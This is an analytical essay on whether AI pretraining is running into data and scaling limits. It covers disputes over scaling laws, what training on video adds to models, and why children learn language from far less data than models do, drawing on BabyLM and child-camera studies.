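The Chinchilla law didn't predict a leap from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though people often cite GPT-4.5 as evidence that scaling has hit a wall. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a compute-optimal model with ten times as many would have a loss only 0.03 to 0.04 lower, roughly the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. The next tenfold increase would lower the loss by about two thirds as much. GPT-4.5 also came out after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and without their kind of training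 it looked weak beside them on mathematics and programming.

Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of Google's Gemini models, reported a very different experience in November 2025. He wrote that the jump from Gemini 2.5 to 3.0 was as big as any his team had seen, with "No walls in sight!" (quoted in Tramel's *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, 2026). This is weak evidence about how much of the gain came from more data or computation, because Vinyals was describing his own company's product and the quotation gives no figures.

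Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and computation, gave the most useful account of the dispute in early 2026, in a reply that discussed Nesov's view. He separated three claims that people often run together:

- **The scaling laws still hold.** Ord thinks this may well be true, and says it is mainly what Nesov was defending.
- **Companies keep increasing pretraining computation at the old rate.** Ord thinks they don't. He puts the annual increase for leading models at less than threefold, down from more than tenfold.
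- **Each tenfold increase is as useful in practice as before.** Ord doubts this too, and suggests that companies may have already trained on all the books, leaving only small gains from things like Reddit comments.

His evidence was that, by Epoch's estimates, OpenAI's leading model at the time used only about twice as much total training computation as the original GPT-4. He also noted that xAI had scaled up the most but had only about the fifth-best model. He concluded that the boost from scaling up pretraining had roughly halved since before GPT-4, and that this might be temporary.

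Nesov's figure of 3.55-fold growth a year doesn't contradict Ord's, because they measured different things. Nesov estimated the capacity of the largest training systems, while Ord estimated the computation that went into pretraining the models companies actually used. A company can build a much larger system and spend the extra capacity on reinforcement learning or on serving customers. Some people attribute the use of smaller models to the cost of serving large ones and see this as a reason to think pretraining hasn't stalled, but Ord sees that cost as part of why it did.

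Ord's first two points are fairly convincing. The third is harder to judge because a company's rank depends on much more than the size of its pretraining run, so xAI's position is poor evidence of how much a tenfold increase helps when everything else is held constant.

### Progress since then, and what caused it

Progress in finished systems has not slowed, even if progress in pretraining has. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests on one scale, GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, puts the growth at 14 points a year since September 2024.

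This is strong evidence against a general stall in AI progress but weak evidence about data, because the use of reinforcement learning grew enormously over the same period. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024, within months of the change in Epoch's trend. A finished system's score reflects both pretraining and later training, so the index could keep rising at the same rate even if adding more text had stopped helping.

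Base models avoid much of this problem because they haven't been trained further. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports scores for 54 saved versions of one model, taken between 0.04 trillion and 4.19 trillion tokens of general pretraining. By 2.5 trillion tokens, the model had made 92% of its total gain on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. The last 1.7 trillion tokens added 2.6 points on MMLU, 2 points on a test of school mathematics and 2.8 points on a test of common sense.

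Ordinary diminishing returns would look much the same, so this may not be a plateau. With the 2024 constants, 90 to 95% of the fall in the data term over that range would also come before 2.5 trillion tokens. The model was still improving when this stage of training ended, and it had used a fraction of the data that the largest open models use.

Newer base models are also clearly better than older ones of similar size. *No Second Run* (2026) compares seven base models on 13 tests of common sense, reasoning, programming, mathematics and science. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 averaged 76.7 and its predecessor, Qwen3, averaged 66.2, though both use about 3 billion parameters for each token. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 73.1, compared with 68.5 for Nemotron 3 Nano, which is the same size.

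These gains are evidence against the idea that pretraining has stopped improving. They don't contradict Ord, who was writing about the returns to more computation and said explicitly that better pretraining methods were a separate matter. They also don't show that more public text caused the improvement. Developers now add worked solutions and other model-written text to pretraining data, including text from models trained with reinforcement learning, so even a base model's score can include some of the benefit of reinforcement learning.

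## What training on video adds

When more text brings only small gains, video is the obvious next source of training data. Its value for intellectual work depends on whether learning from video also makes a model better at tasks that don't involve seeing. Video makes models better at interpreting pictures and predicting how objects move, but the best experiments so far suggest that, with current methods, it has little effect on how well they handle text.

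### Why a frame is harder to predict than a word

A language model picks its next token from a fixed list, often of about 100,000, so it can give every candidate a probability. A video has too many possible next frames to list. Even a small colour frame of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible frames has more than 360,000 digits.

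A developer could instead have the model predict a single frame and add up the squared differences between its pixels and the true ones, but this rewards blur. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right. If 1 marks where the ball ends up and 0 marks where it doesn't, the two outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A model that always predicts "left" has an error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages 1. A model that predicts (0.5, 0.5), a faint ball on both sides, always has an error of 0.5. The blurred frame scores better even though it can never happen. A language model doesn't have this problem, because it can give "left" and "right" a 50% chance each.

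### Three ways to learn from video

One approach keeps next-token prediction and applies it to the tokens that an encoder makes from each frame. Some developers then round each token to the nearest entry in a fixed list, which gives the model a finite choice again but loses detail. Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, keep each token as a list of 2,048 numbers. Their model reads the tokens row by row and frame by frame, and produces a guess v̂ at the next token v. The loss is

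1 − (v̂ · v)/(|v̂| |v|)

which is zero when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The video needs no captions.

Many video generators use diffusion, which trains a model to remove noise. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, use a version that works like this:

1. An encoder turns a frame into a set of numbers, z.
2. The training program mixes z with random noise ε in a random proportion t, giving (1 − t)ε + tz. At t = 0 this is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean frame.
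3. The model learns to predict z − ε, the direction from the noise to the clean frame.
4. To generate a frame, the model starts from pure noise and moves a little in the predicted direction, 25 times.

The early steps settle roughly where the ball goes, and the later steps fill in detail to match, so the result is one sharp future instead of an average of several.

The third approach gives up on predicting pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, hide parts of a clip and train a model to predict an abstract summary of the hidden parts. The loss is

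‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖

The encoder E summarises x, the visible part of the clip. The predictor P uses that summary and m, the positions of the hidden parts, to predict a summary of those parts. The correct answer comes from Ē, a slowly updated copy of E that processes the whole clip, y. Training doesn't adjust Ē to improve the predictions, because the model could then succeed by giving every clip the same summary.

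A summary can leave out details that nobody could predict, which is why LeCun, a co-author, has long argued for this kind of method.

### V-JEPA 2 and robot arms

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2, which has up to 1 billion parameters, on more than a million hours of publicly available video and a million still images. They then froze the model and added a smaller predictor, which they trained on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The recordings included the arm's position in each frame, so the predictor could learn how a movement changes the scene. The recordings included no information about what task the robot was attempting or whether it succeeded.

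A user gives the system a picture of the goal. The system predicts the results of hundreds of possible movements and picks the one whose predicted summary is closest to the summary of the goal. The arm makes that movement and the system plans again. The team ran 10 trials of each task in each of two laboratories that were not in the training data. They compared the system with Octo, a robot model pretrained on more than a million robot recordings and then trained further on the same collection of arm videos.

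| Task | V-JEPA 2 with robot data | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These results are impressive for 62 hours of robot data, although the tasks are simple. For the last two tasks, the system also got pictures of the intermediate stages, which may be why it placed a cup more reliably than it grasped one. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. The comparison with Octo doesn't isolate the benefit of video, because the two systems choose their movements differently.

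A second comparison suggests that the learning method matters more than the amount of video. The team gave the same robot training to Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that had learned from 20 million hours of video. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never successfully picked up and placed an object. The comparison was somewhat uneven because Cosmos evaluated only a tenth as many candidate movements at each step.

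Training on more video improved V-JEPA 2's scores surprisingly little. Going from 2 million to 22 million videos raised its average on six recognition tests by 1 percentage point, while making the model about three times larger raised it by 1.5 points. In a separate experiment, choosing better YouTube scenes added 1.4 points. Part of that gain was to be expected, because the team chose scenes that resembled the training data for several tests, including three of the six.

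HowTo100M, a collection of YouTube tutorials, made up about 8% of the hours of video before filtering but supplied 32% of the training samples. The team chose these shares by trial and error, which suggests that an hour of tutorials is more useful for training than an hour of ordinary YouTube video. The evidence is weak, because the shares also reflect what worked with the other sources in the mixture.

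### Visual tasks that Veo 3 wasn't trained for

Large language models can do many tasks that nobody specifically trained them to do. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of Veo 3, Google's video generator at the time. They gave it a picture and an instruction, such as moving a red circle through a maze to a green one, and judged the eight-second video it produced. They analysed 18,384 videos across 62 tasks that they judged informally and seven that they measured.

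Veo 3 could outline objects, remove backgrounds, show which things float and complete symmetrical patterns. It found a legal route through 5 × 5 mazes within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released a few months earlier. Allowing ten attempts is generous, because in practice someone would have to pick out the correct video.

Veo 3 could solve only some visual analogies, in which the model has to apply a change shown on one object to another. It could handle changes of colour and size, but on reflections and rotations it scored below the 33% expected from guessing, which suggests a systematic mistake. It also failed to show how to fold laundry or how to get a sofa through a small door.

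Some of Veo 3's successes may not come from video. The public version passes each instruction through a language model that rewrites it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that also accepts pictures, couldn't reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles or a navigation task from the picture alone. When they typed out the mazes as text characters, Gemini beat Veo 3 on the small ones but fell behind on 9 × 9 mazes.

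A video model can solve some spatial problems step by step, and on larger mazes it did better than a good language model from 2025. This ability could help an architect or a surgeon more than a tax adviser. The study didn't test whether it carries over to problems that aren't naturally visual.

### Whether video generators learn physical laws

A video generator that produces a convincing falling ball may have learned how gravity works, or it may be imitating similar clips. It is hard to tell which until the generator faces a situation unlike those in its training videos.

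Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether video models learn physical laws or copy training examples. They used simple simulated videos of moving and colliding objects, governed by known laws. Within the range of the training data, the models' predictions were essentially perfect. On new combinations of familiar elements, they improved with scale. They failed outside the range of the training data, even when scaled up. Kang and colleagues found that the models copied the closest training example, matching first on colour, then on size, speed and shape. A model that had seen only red balls and blue squares would therefore tend to treat a blue ball like a blue square.

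Commercial generators learn from far more varied footage, but they also do badly when the conditions change. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysResponse*, gave ten generators 100 scenes of household objects, with instructions that specified gravity, friction or starting speed. For each generated video, they ran a physics simulator with many values to find the one that matched best. On physically correct videos, this method recovered the three quantities with errors of 1 to 4%. Even the best generators' errors were more than ten times as large.

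The numbers in the instructions had little effect on the videos. The instructions for one video specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared, but objects fell as if gravity were 11.8, which is stronger than Earth's. That video came from the generator that was most accurate on gravity. Across the ten generators, the correlation between the requested gravity and the gravity in the video ranged from −0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.77 for correct videos.

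Li and colleagues also tested video generators on pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. In one pair, a fast book knocks a can onto a shelf and a slower one leaves it on the table. A generator that always leaves the can on the table gets one scene right without learning anything about speed. No generator got both scenes right in even half of the pairs, although many of the instructions described the outcome.

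This is partly a gap in public video. Almost all of it shows Earth's gravity, and a clip of a sliding book rarely comes with the coefficient of friction. Further training on 72,000 simulated videos with known physical values reduced the errors, including on real videos and on kinds of interaction absent from that training. A developer could use published physics to write a simulator that makes such videos, so public data might still be enough here as raw material.

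A model that generates unrealistic videos may still have learned some physics. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that the internal states of video generators contain a clear signal of whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the videos they produce break physical laws. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), six generators adapted to show a hanging object during an earthquake learned a subtle nonlinear part of its motion. That part accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training data, and the training didn't directly reward correct physics. But the models couldn't make the object swing properly when they started from a single frame, perhaps partly because a still image doesn't show how fast an object is already moving.

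The tests can be flawed. Physics-IQ, a widely used one, compares generated videos with recordings of 66 real experiments. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that 69 of the benchmark's 198 prompts were unclear or wrong, and that 59 recordings contained movement unrelated to the experiment. When they fixed these problems and changed the scoring, the top model of the six they tested dropped to third. The original Physics-IQ study found that how realistic a video looks is a very poor guide to whether its physics is right. That finding, which the audit didn't overturn, is a good reason to ignore impressive demonstrations.

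### Whether video improves language and reasoning

For accounting or legal work, a model's ability to predict how a can will fall matters less than whether it learns anything from video that it can use in text. Tong and colleagues tested this by training two models from scratch, one on 520 billion tokens of text and the other on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of raw video. They compared the models' perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between.

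The model trained with video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than the text-only model, but did slightly worse on a second collection that was less like the training text. Half a trillion tokens of video did almost no harm, but they helped the model very little in predicting text. Another 520 billion tokens of text wouldn't have helped much either, lowering perplexity by about 2% according to the 2024 constants for the Chinchilla law.

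Hwang and colleagues measured abilities more directly. They took Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that Alibaba had trained on text, and trained it further on 7 million silent clips from YouTube. Each clip had 16 frames taken five seconds apart, so the clips covered about 155,000 hours. They then trained both this model and a copy that had not been trained on the clips on the same set of pictures paired with questions and answers.

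Training on video improved the model's visual understanding. Its average score rose from 49.7% to 52.6% on four video tests and from 48.7% to 53.8% on ten image tests. Its score for reading charts rose by 8 points, even though presumably few YouTube clips contain charts.

The average over 14 text tests was 48.9% with video and 48.0% without. This looks like a small gain in reasoning, but both models had become worse than the original Qwen3 at reasoning, because the training on pictures had damaged that ability. The video only reduced the damage:

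| Test | Change from the original, without video | Change from the original, with video |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −23.5 points | −18.6 points |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | −17.7 points | −16.5 points |
| Multi-step reasoning (BBH) | −15.0 points | −9.5 points |

Hwang and colleagues suggest that the model had already adapted to visual tokens, so the later training had to change it less. General knowledge and common sense stayed about the same in all three models.

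The visual gains also stopped early. They came within the first 30% of the video training, or about 46,000 hours, and the averages then moved by less than half a point. If that also happened in larger models, the billions of hours on YouTube would help much less than their token count suggests. But a model with 1.7 billion parameters may have been too small to learn more, so this result is weak evidence about the largest systems.

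One encouraging sign suggests that visual training transfers to text. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports that models trained on visual data and text together got better at spatial reasoning in text-only questions. Visual experience should help most with questions like these, such as whether a cupboard door can open when a table stands in front of it. It would be more surprising, and more important for desk jobs, if video improved a model's algebra or its reading of contracts.

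All these experiments used silent frames or still pictures, so they leave out whatever a model could learn from transcripts of the speech.

### When text and visual data compete

A model has limited capacity, so capacity used for pictures isn't available for words. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023) added a term to the usual scaling law to account for how two kinds of data interact. The term lowers the predicted loss when they help each other and raises it when they compete. Shukor and colleagues (2025) studied scaling for models that take in pictures but produce only text. Tong and colleagues fitted separate laws for text and pictures in a single model that produces both.

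One study found that captions harm a model's language more than pictures do. Adding raw video to the training data left text prediction almost unchanged, but adding pictures with captions made it worse. The likely reason is that captions differ from ordinary web text, since the captions that differed most did more harm. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) is consistent with this. Its fitted law includes a weight for how well training transfers between text and visual data, which was about 1 for documents that mix text with pictures and about 0 for captioned pictures.

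When one kind of data does help with another, it is mostly text that helps vision. In the experiments by Tong and colleagues, adding text consistently made the model better at generating pictures, while adding pictures did little to improve its text. General data also helped with specific visual skills. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of either video, text or captioned pictures beat one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. For predicting what a moving robot's camera would see next, raw video was the most useful addition, and 1% of specialised navigation data was nearly enough.

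The need for visual data also grows faster than the need for text as models get larger. The best amount of text grew with training computation C as C^0.53, and the best amount of visual data as C^0.63. Between a model with 1 billion parameters and one with a trillion, the ratio of visual data to text has to rise 51-fold.

If the smaller model needed equal amounts of text and visual tokens, the trillion-parameter model would need 20 trillion text tokens and about 1,000 trillion visual tokens. At one frame a second and 250 tokens a frame, YouTube has about 2,000 trillion visual tokens, so the footage might be just enough. But training on it would take around 50 times as much computation as training on the text. Sparse models reduce this problem, since by the same calculation their ratio of visual to text tokens rises only about 10-fold.

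Rare things remain a problem. Udandarao and colleagues (2024) found that, for models that learn from captioned pictures, each equal gain in accuracy at recognising a concept requires multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. If ten times as many pictures of a machine part add 10 percentage points, going from 50% to 80% takes 1,000 times as many. Public video contains enough footage of cats for this, but probably not enough of a particular fault in a gas turbine.

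### From human video to robots

Physical skills are not intellectual work, but they are the clearest test of how much watching can replace practice. By late 2026, training on video of people had reduced the need for recorded robot practice a good deal, but had not eliminated it. Most of the progress came from first-person footage, which shows the hands at work.

Estimates of its value vary with the comparison. In *HumanNet* (2026), a model first trained on 1,000 hours of such footage did about as well on later robot tasks as one first trained on 100 hours of robot data. *HumanScale* (2026) gives a much more favourable result. There, 5,000 hours of human footage prepared a robot better for unfamiliar conditions than 5,000 hours of recordings from several kinds of robot did, and the benefit of the robot recordings levelled off sooner. The human footage was probably more varied, since the researchers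 had selected it for its range of objects, skills and places.

More footage also keeps helping. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that as the training data grew to more than 20,000 hours, the error in predicting hand movements fell by about the same amount with each doubling, with no sign of levelling off. Models with lower error also performed better on a real robot. According to *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), another project, Dyna-2, has extended this kind of training to a million hours and still found improvements.

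These systems still need some robot data before they work well on a particular machine. EgoScale, for example, adds a small set of matched human and robot recordings. *EgoStudy* (2026) notes that differences between how people and robots move can limit what transfers, even with accurate tracking of human hands.

Much of this footage also differs from ordinary public video. EgoScale uses footage paired with a record of the hand movements, and leaves learning from unlabelled video to future work. Most cooking videos on YouTube show the hands from across the counter, and none records how hard the cook presses on the knife.

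## Why people need so much less data

Models need vastly more data than people do, whether they train on text, video or both. If developers could close even part of this gap, they could get much more out of public data. How much of it they can close depends on why people learn so efficiently, which researchers haven't settled.

### How many words a person takes in

The blog Educating Silicon estimates that a 20-year-old has heard and read about 150 million words, or 200 million tokens. This assumes that people hear about 5 million words a year and that a keen reader reads up to 5 million more by finishing a book a week. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many. The blog's range of 100 to 200 million words puts the ratio between about 56,000 and 113,000.

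Child-language researchers have studied the early years more closely, but their figures still vary widely. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses 13,000 words a day, or 19 million by age four. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) lists three published ranges for age five: 15 to 55 million words, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million. For older children, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) uses 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. Based on the widest range for age five, Llama 3 was trained on between 190,000 and 1.9 million times as much language as a child that age has encountered.

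These ratios somewhat overstate the gap between models and people, because Llama 3 learned far more facts than any 20-year-old knows, and much of its training text went toward learning them. A better measure is how much text each learner needs to acquire the same skill.

### Models trained on human amounts of text

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, comes close to this. Entrants in its main track train a model on at most 100 million words, and a smaller track allows 10 million. The organisers supply a collection of text that includes conversations with children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles.

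The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed the best models. The top one, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score roughly 90%.

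That looks close to human, but a third of GPT-BERT's training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model. Average scores also hide some bad failures. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, English speakers say "Can the boy who is smiling swim?" A learner who just moved the first auxiliary verb would say "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" Children very rarely make this kind of error. In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), models trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children preferred questions built on a word-order rule like this. Bazin and colleagues found that later models barely beat guessing on question formation, even when trained on 50 million words, which is about as many as a child has heard by the time its grammar is adult-like.

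Progress has been slow in the BabyLM Challenge's 100-million-word track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no 2025 entry in that track beat the baselines, which included the previous year's winning design. The best entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while the best baseline averaged 63.0. In the 10-million-word track, the winner beat the best baseline by one point.

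Scores from 2026 come from the entrants' own papers, and the pattern is similar:

- **Grammar.** *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives the best English BLiMP score posted by early May as 80.75%, for a model trained on about 100 million words. With 10 million words, an entry described in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) scored 72.3%, eighth among 127.
- **Everyday knowledge.** A larger model from the same project had the top score in the 100-million-word track on EWoK, which tests whether a model can tell plausible situations from implausible ones. That score was 59.5%, and guessing gives 50%.
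- **Keeping track of objects.** Models have to say what is in a box after several items have moved. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), models trained on 10 million words scored between 15% and 24%. With five answers to choose from, as in the 2025 version, guessing gives 20%.

The same paper's results suggest that more text of this kind improves a model's grammar before its knowledge of the world. When the training text grew from 10 to 37 million words, one model's score rose from 70% to 75% on BLiMP, which tests grammar, and from 50.5% to 51.9% on EWoK, which tests basic world knowledge.

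Some 2025 entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so on basic grammar the gap between people and models is far smaller than 75,000-fold. The gap is larger for other skills. Models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at judging how much information a speaker should give. The organisers also found that models trained on this little data can't reliably learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. They cite earlier work in which the mechanism for this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 12 to 25 times as much as a 20-year-old has heard and read.

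### Video from cameras worn by children

A child also sees what people are talking about. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) tested how much this helps, using 61 hours of video from a camera one child wore from time to time between 6 and 25 months of age. They trained a model to match the frames with transcripts of what people were saying. Given a word and four frames, it picked the right frame 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On pictures of similar objects against plain backgrounds, its score fell to about 35%.

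This result is impressive given that the model trained on only about 1% of the child's waking hours. It shows that a fairly general learning method can connect common nouns to objects without built-in knowledge of language. But the main test covered only 22 words, and the model didn't learn to speak or reason.

Emin Orhan's estimates for object recognition show how uncertain extrapolation from such video can be. In 2021 he calculated that the methods of the time would need between a million and a billion years of human-like visual experience to recognise objects as well as people do. In 2023 he trained larger models on up to 5,000 hours of video, and estimated that a model with 2.5 billion parameters and sharper images could match people after 20,000 hours. By LeCun's figure for waking hours, a child has been awake that long by about age five. If the second estimate is right, there may be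 no large data gap between people and models in vision, but nobody seems to have trained such a model to check.

Newer recordings cover more families. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of speech in 20 English-speaking homes, without any images. The transcripts came from BabyView, a collection of about 1,500 hours of head-camera video. One model trained on all 2.8 million tokens scored 67% on a simple grammar test, while models trained on a single family's speech averaged 55%. No model did better than guessing on everyday knowledge.

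Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million words of child-style dialogue written by GPT-4. On tests of meaning and knowledge, these models improved more with added data than the models trained on real speech did. Parents talking to a toddler rarely say that a cup is smaller than a table, because the child can see it. A text-only model trained on their speech therefore misses information that the child had.

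No model in these experiments was trained on everything one child sees and hears. Even CHILDES, the main archive of conversations with children, has only about 29 million English words, gathered from many children.

### Children learn faster as they go

Children may need less data partly because they get better at learning. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed vocabulary reports from the parents of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age t as

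odds ∝ t^κ

If each hour of speech taught the child the same amount, κ would be 1, but Frank's estimates were between 10.6 and 13.3. If a child has a 5% chance of saying a particular word at 18 months, the chance at 24 months would be under 7% with κ at 1 and about 53% with κ at 10.6.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, close to the total a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ was about 1. Each new batch of text removed a constant share of the remaining error, as the scaling laws predict.

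This is one of the clearest measured differences between the two kinds of learner, but its cause is uncertain. Older children have better memories, process speech faster, and can use words they know to work out new ones. Frank relied on parents' reports of what children say, so κ would also rise as children got better at pronouncing words, even if they learned no more efficiently. He notes that fitting a statistical model can't establish a mechanism. A stronger test would be to teach children of different ages the same invented words and count how many times each child had to hear them to learn them.

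If the difference is real, developers would want a training method in which early learning reduces the data needed for later learning. Large models do something like this within a prompt, where they can learn a new word from one definition. But they need billions of tokens of training to gain this ability, and they usually don't retain the word after the conversation ends.

### Whether evolution did most of the learning

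In *The real data wall is billions of years of evolution*, the blogger dynomight rejects the comparison with a single human lifetime, arguing that people learn quickly because evolution had already processed an enormous amount of experience. On this view, pretraining has to make up for evolution as well as childhood, and human efficiency doesn't prove that a model starting from random numbers could learn as efficiently. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly thinks language models lack a genome and the millions of years that went into forming one, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where he works.

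The usual reply is that the genome is too small to store much knowledge. It has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or about 775 megabytes. At 4 bytes a token, Llama 3's training text takes up 60 million megabytes. Even if the whole genome encoded facts about the world, it could hold only about as much as the 200 million tokens a person hears and reads by age 20, and most of it serves other purposes, such as building the liver.

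This reply rules out evolution having given people the equivalent of a huge library, but not a small and very useful inheritance, such as a good layout for the brain, a good learning rule, and a tendency to look at faces. A short set of instructions can still be very hard to find. A commenter on dynomight's post expects that a very intelligent model without much world knowledge could fit on a thumb drive, but that finding the right bits will take a huge amount of data and computation, as it did for evolution. The response expressed less certainty about this and suggested that evolution may not have selected very hard for intelligence.

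Zador thinks the genome's small size may have helped. As CSHL describes his idea, the genome had no room to specify every connection, so evolution had to pass on compact rules for building a brain that can adapt. He and his colleagues wrote an algorithm that compresses a neural network in a similar way. To support the idea that such an inheritance explains human efficiency, someone would have to find a starting point, well under a gigabyte, that lets a network learn language from 50 million words. The search might use far more data than the starting point saved, but developers would have to do it only once.

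In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that evolution has probably prepared people well for vision, hearing and movement. He recalled that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, even though young children are mostly at home and see little variety. But he doesn't think this explains why people also learn mathematics and programming well, since those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He concludes that people may have a better general learning method.

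His argument is good evidence against specialised instincts for calculus. It is weaker evidence against an inherited ability that evolved for something else, such as planning or following a story, and that people now use to write programs. People also bring earlier learning to a new task. A commenter in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects to comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons with the whole training of a self-driving car, because the teenager already has years of experience of the world. The lessons are closer to the short training that developers give a model after pretraining.

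### Senses, curiosity and thought

Sight, touch and action give people a great deal of data that no word count includes. If this data explained why people need so few words to learn language, models given pictures should learn more from the same number of words, but so far they haven't. Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlacil (2025), in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop*, confirmed earlier findings that small models trained with images do worse on language-only tests. The only new multimodal entry in the 2025 BabyLM challenge scored well below the baselines. These models were trained on captioned photographs, though, which are a poor substitute for picking up a cup while a parent names it. Blind people's normal intelligence suggests that sight isn't essential, but nobody has run a comparable test for touch and movement.

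People also choose what to pay attention to. A child puzzled by a lock will try it again and ignore a door they can already open. BabyLM entrants have often tried the simplest version of this, arranging text from easy to hard, but it hasn't helped consistently. Selecting text by the model's own uncertainty or errors works better, according to Charpentier and colleagues. But the gains are modest, as with the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track, which concentrated on words it predicted poorly. Convincing evidence for this explanation would be a model that chose its own examples and matched an ordinary model with, say, a hundredth of the data.

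Asking questions may help more than choosing what to read. In one 2025 entry, a small model wrote stories and a larger model graded them for coherence, readability and creativity. With less than a million tokens of this interaction, the small model improved about as much in some respects as a model trained on 100 million tokens. The larger model had learned from far more text than any child hears, so this is better evidence that a good teacher helps than that a model can learn from little data.

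The last common explanation is that people revisit their experiences many times in memory, dreams and thought. The BabyLM organisers at first used this to justify unlimited passes through the training text. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for it, and that a child hears each sentence only once. The organisers have since limited training to ten passes, because they consider dozens or hundreds of repetitions unrealistic.

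Rough arithmetic gives the idea some support. A common estimate is that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, though this could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. That is about 6 × 10^23 operations over 20 years, around a tenth of what it took to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Since a person learns from far fewer words, by this estimate they use thousands of times as much computation on each word as the model did. Most of it goes to seeing, moving and other tasks, but even a small fraction would be a lot of computation for thinking about what someone said. Sutskever raised a related worry that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make human learning harder to copy.

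If people need less data because they think more about what they read, models should improve a lot when given more computation on a fixed text. They do improve, but Kim and colleagues' best ensemble needed about 10,000 times the usual computation to match the results of training on 3.75 times as much text. Current methods seem to waste most of the extra computation, perhaps because a model only repeats the same training task, while a person thinking about a page can notice that it contradicts another one.

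### What researchers have tried since Sutskever's interview

Sutskever says a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but understands what they know more deeply, and doesn't make the mistakes models make. He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He contrasts this student with one who practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and probably has the better career.

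One remedy Sutskever discussed is a value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a learner driver can feel that a turn was clumsy. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model gets a score only after thousands of steps. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he said anything they can do can be done without them, only more slowly. So he doesn't think they are the missing principle. He has ideas about what that principle is, but said he couldn't discuss them publicly.

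The public attempts since then have been small. Besides the model in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, they include two entries in the 2026 BabyLM challenge. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reused the same layers several times. It scored 71.2% on BLiMP with a tenth of the parameters of the official GPT-2 baseline, which scored 65.2%, but it did slightly worse than that baseline on most other tests. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) led the multilingual track at the time of submission, 11 points above its baseline. It used a larger model that reads single characters, and had another language model summarise and translate the training text. Companies may have made more progress in private, but no published result comes close to human efficiency.

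### How a fivefold saving compares with the gap

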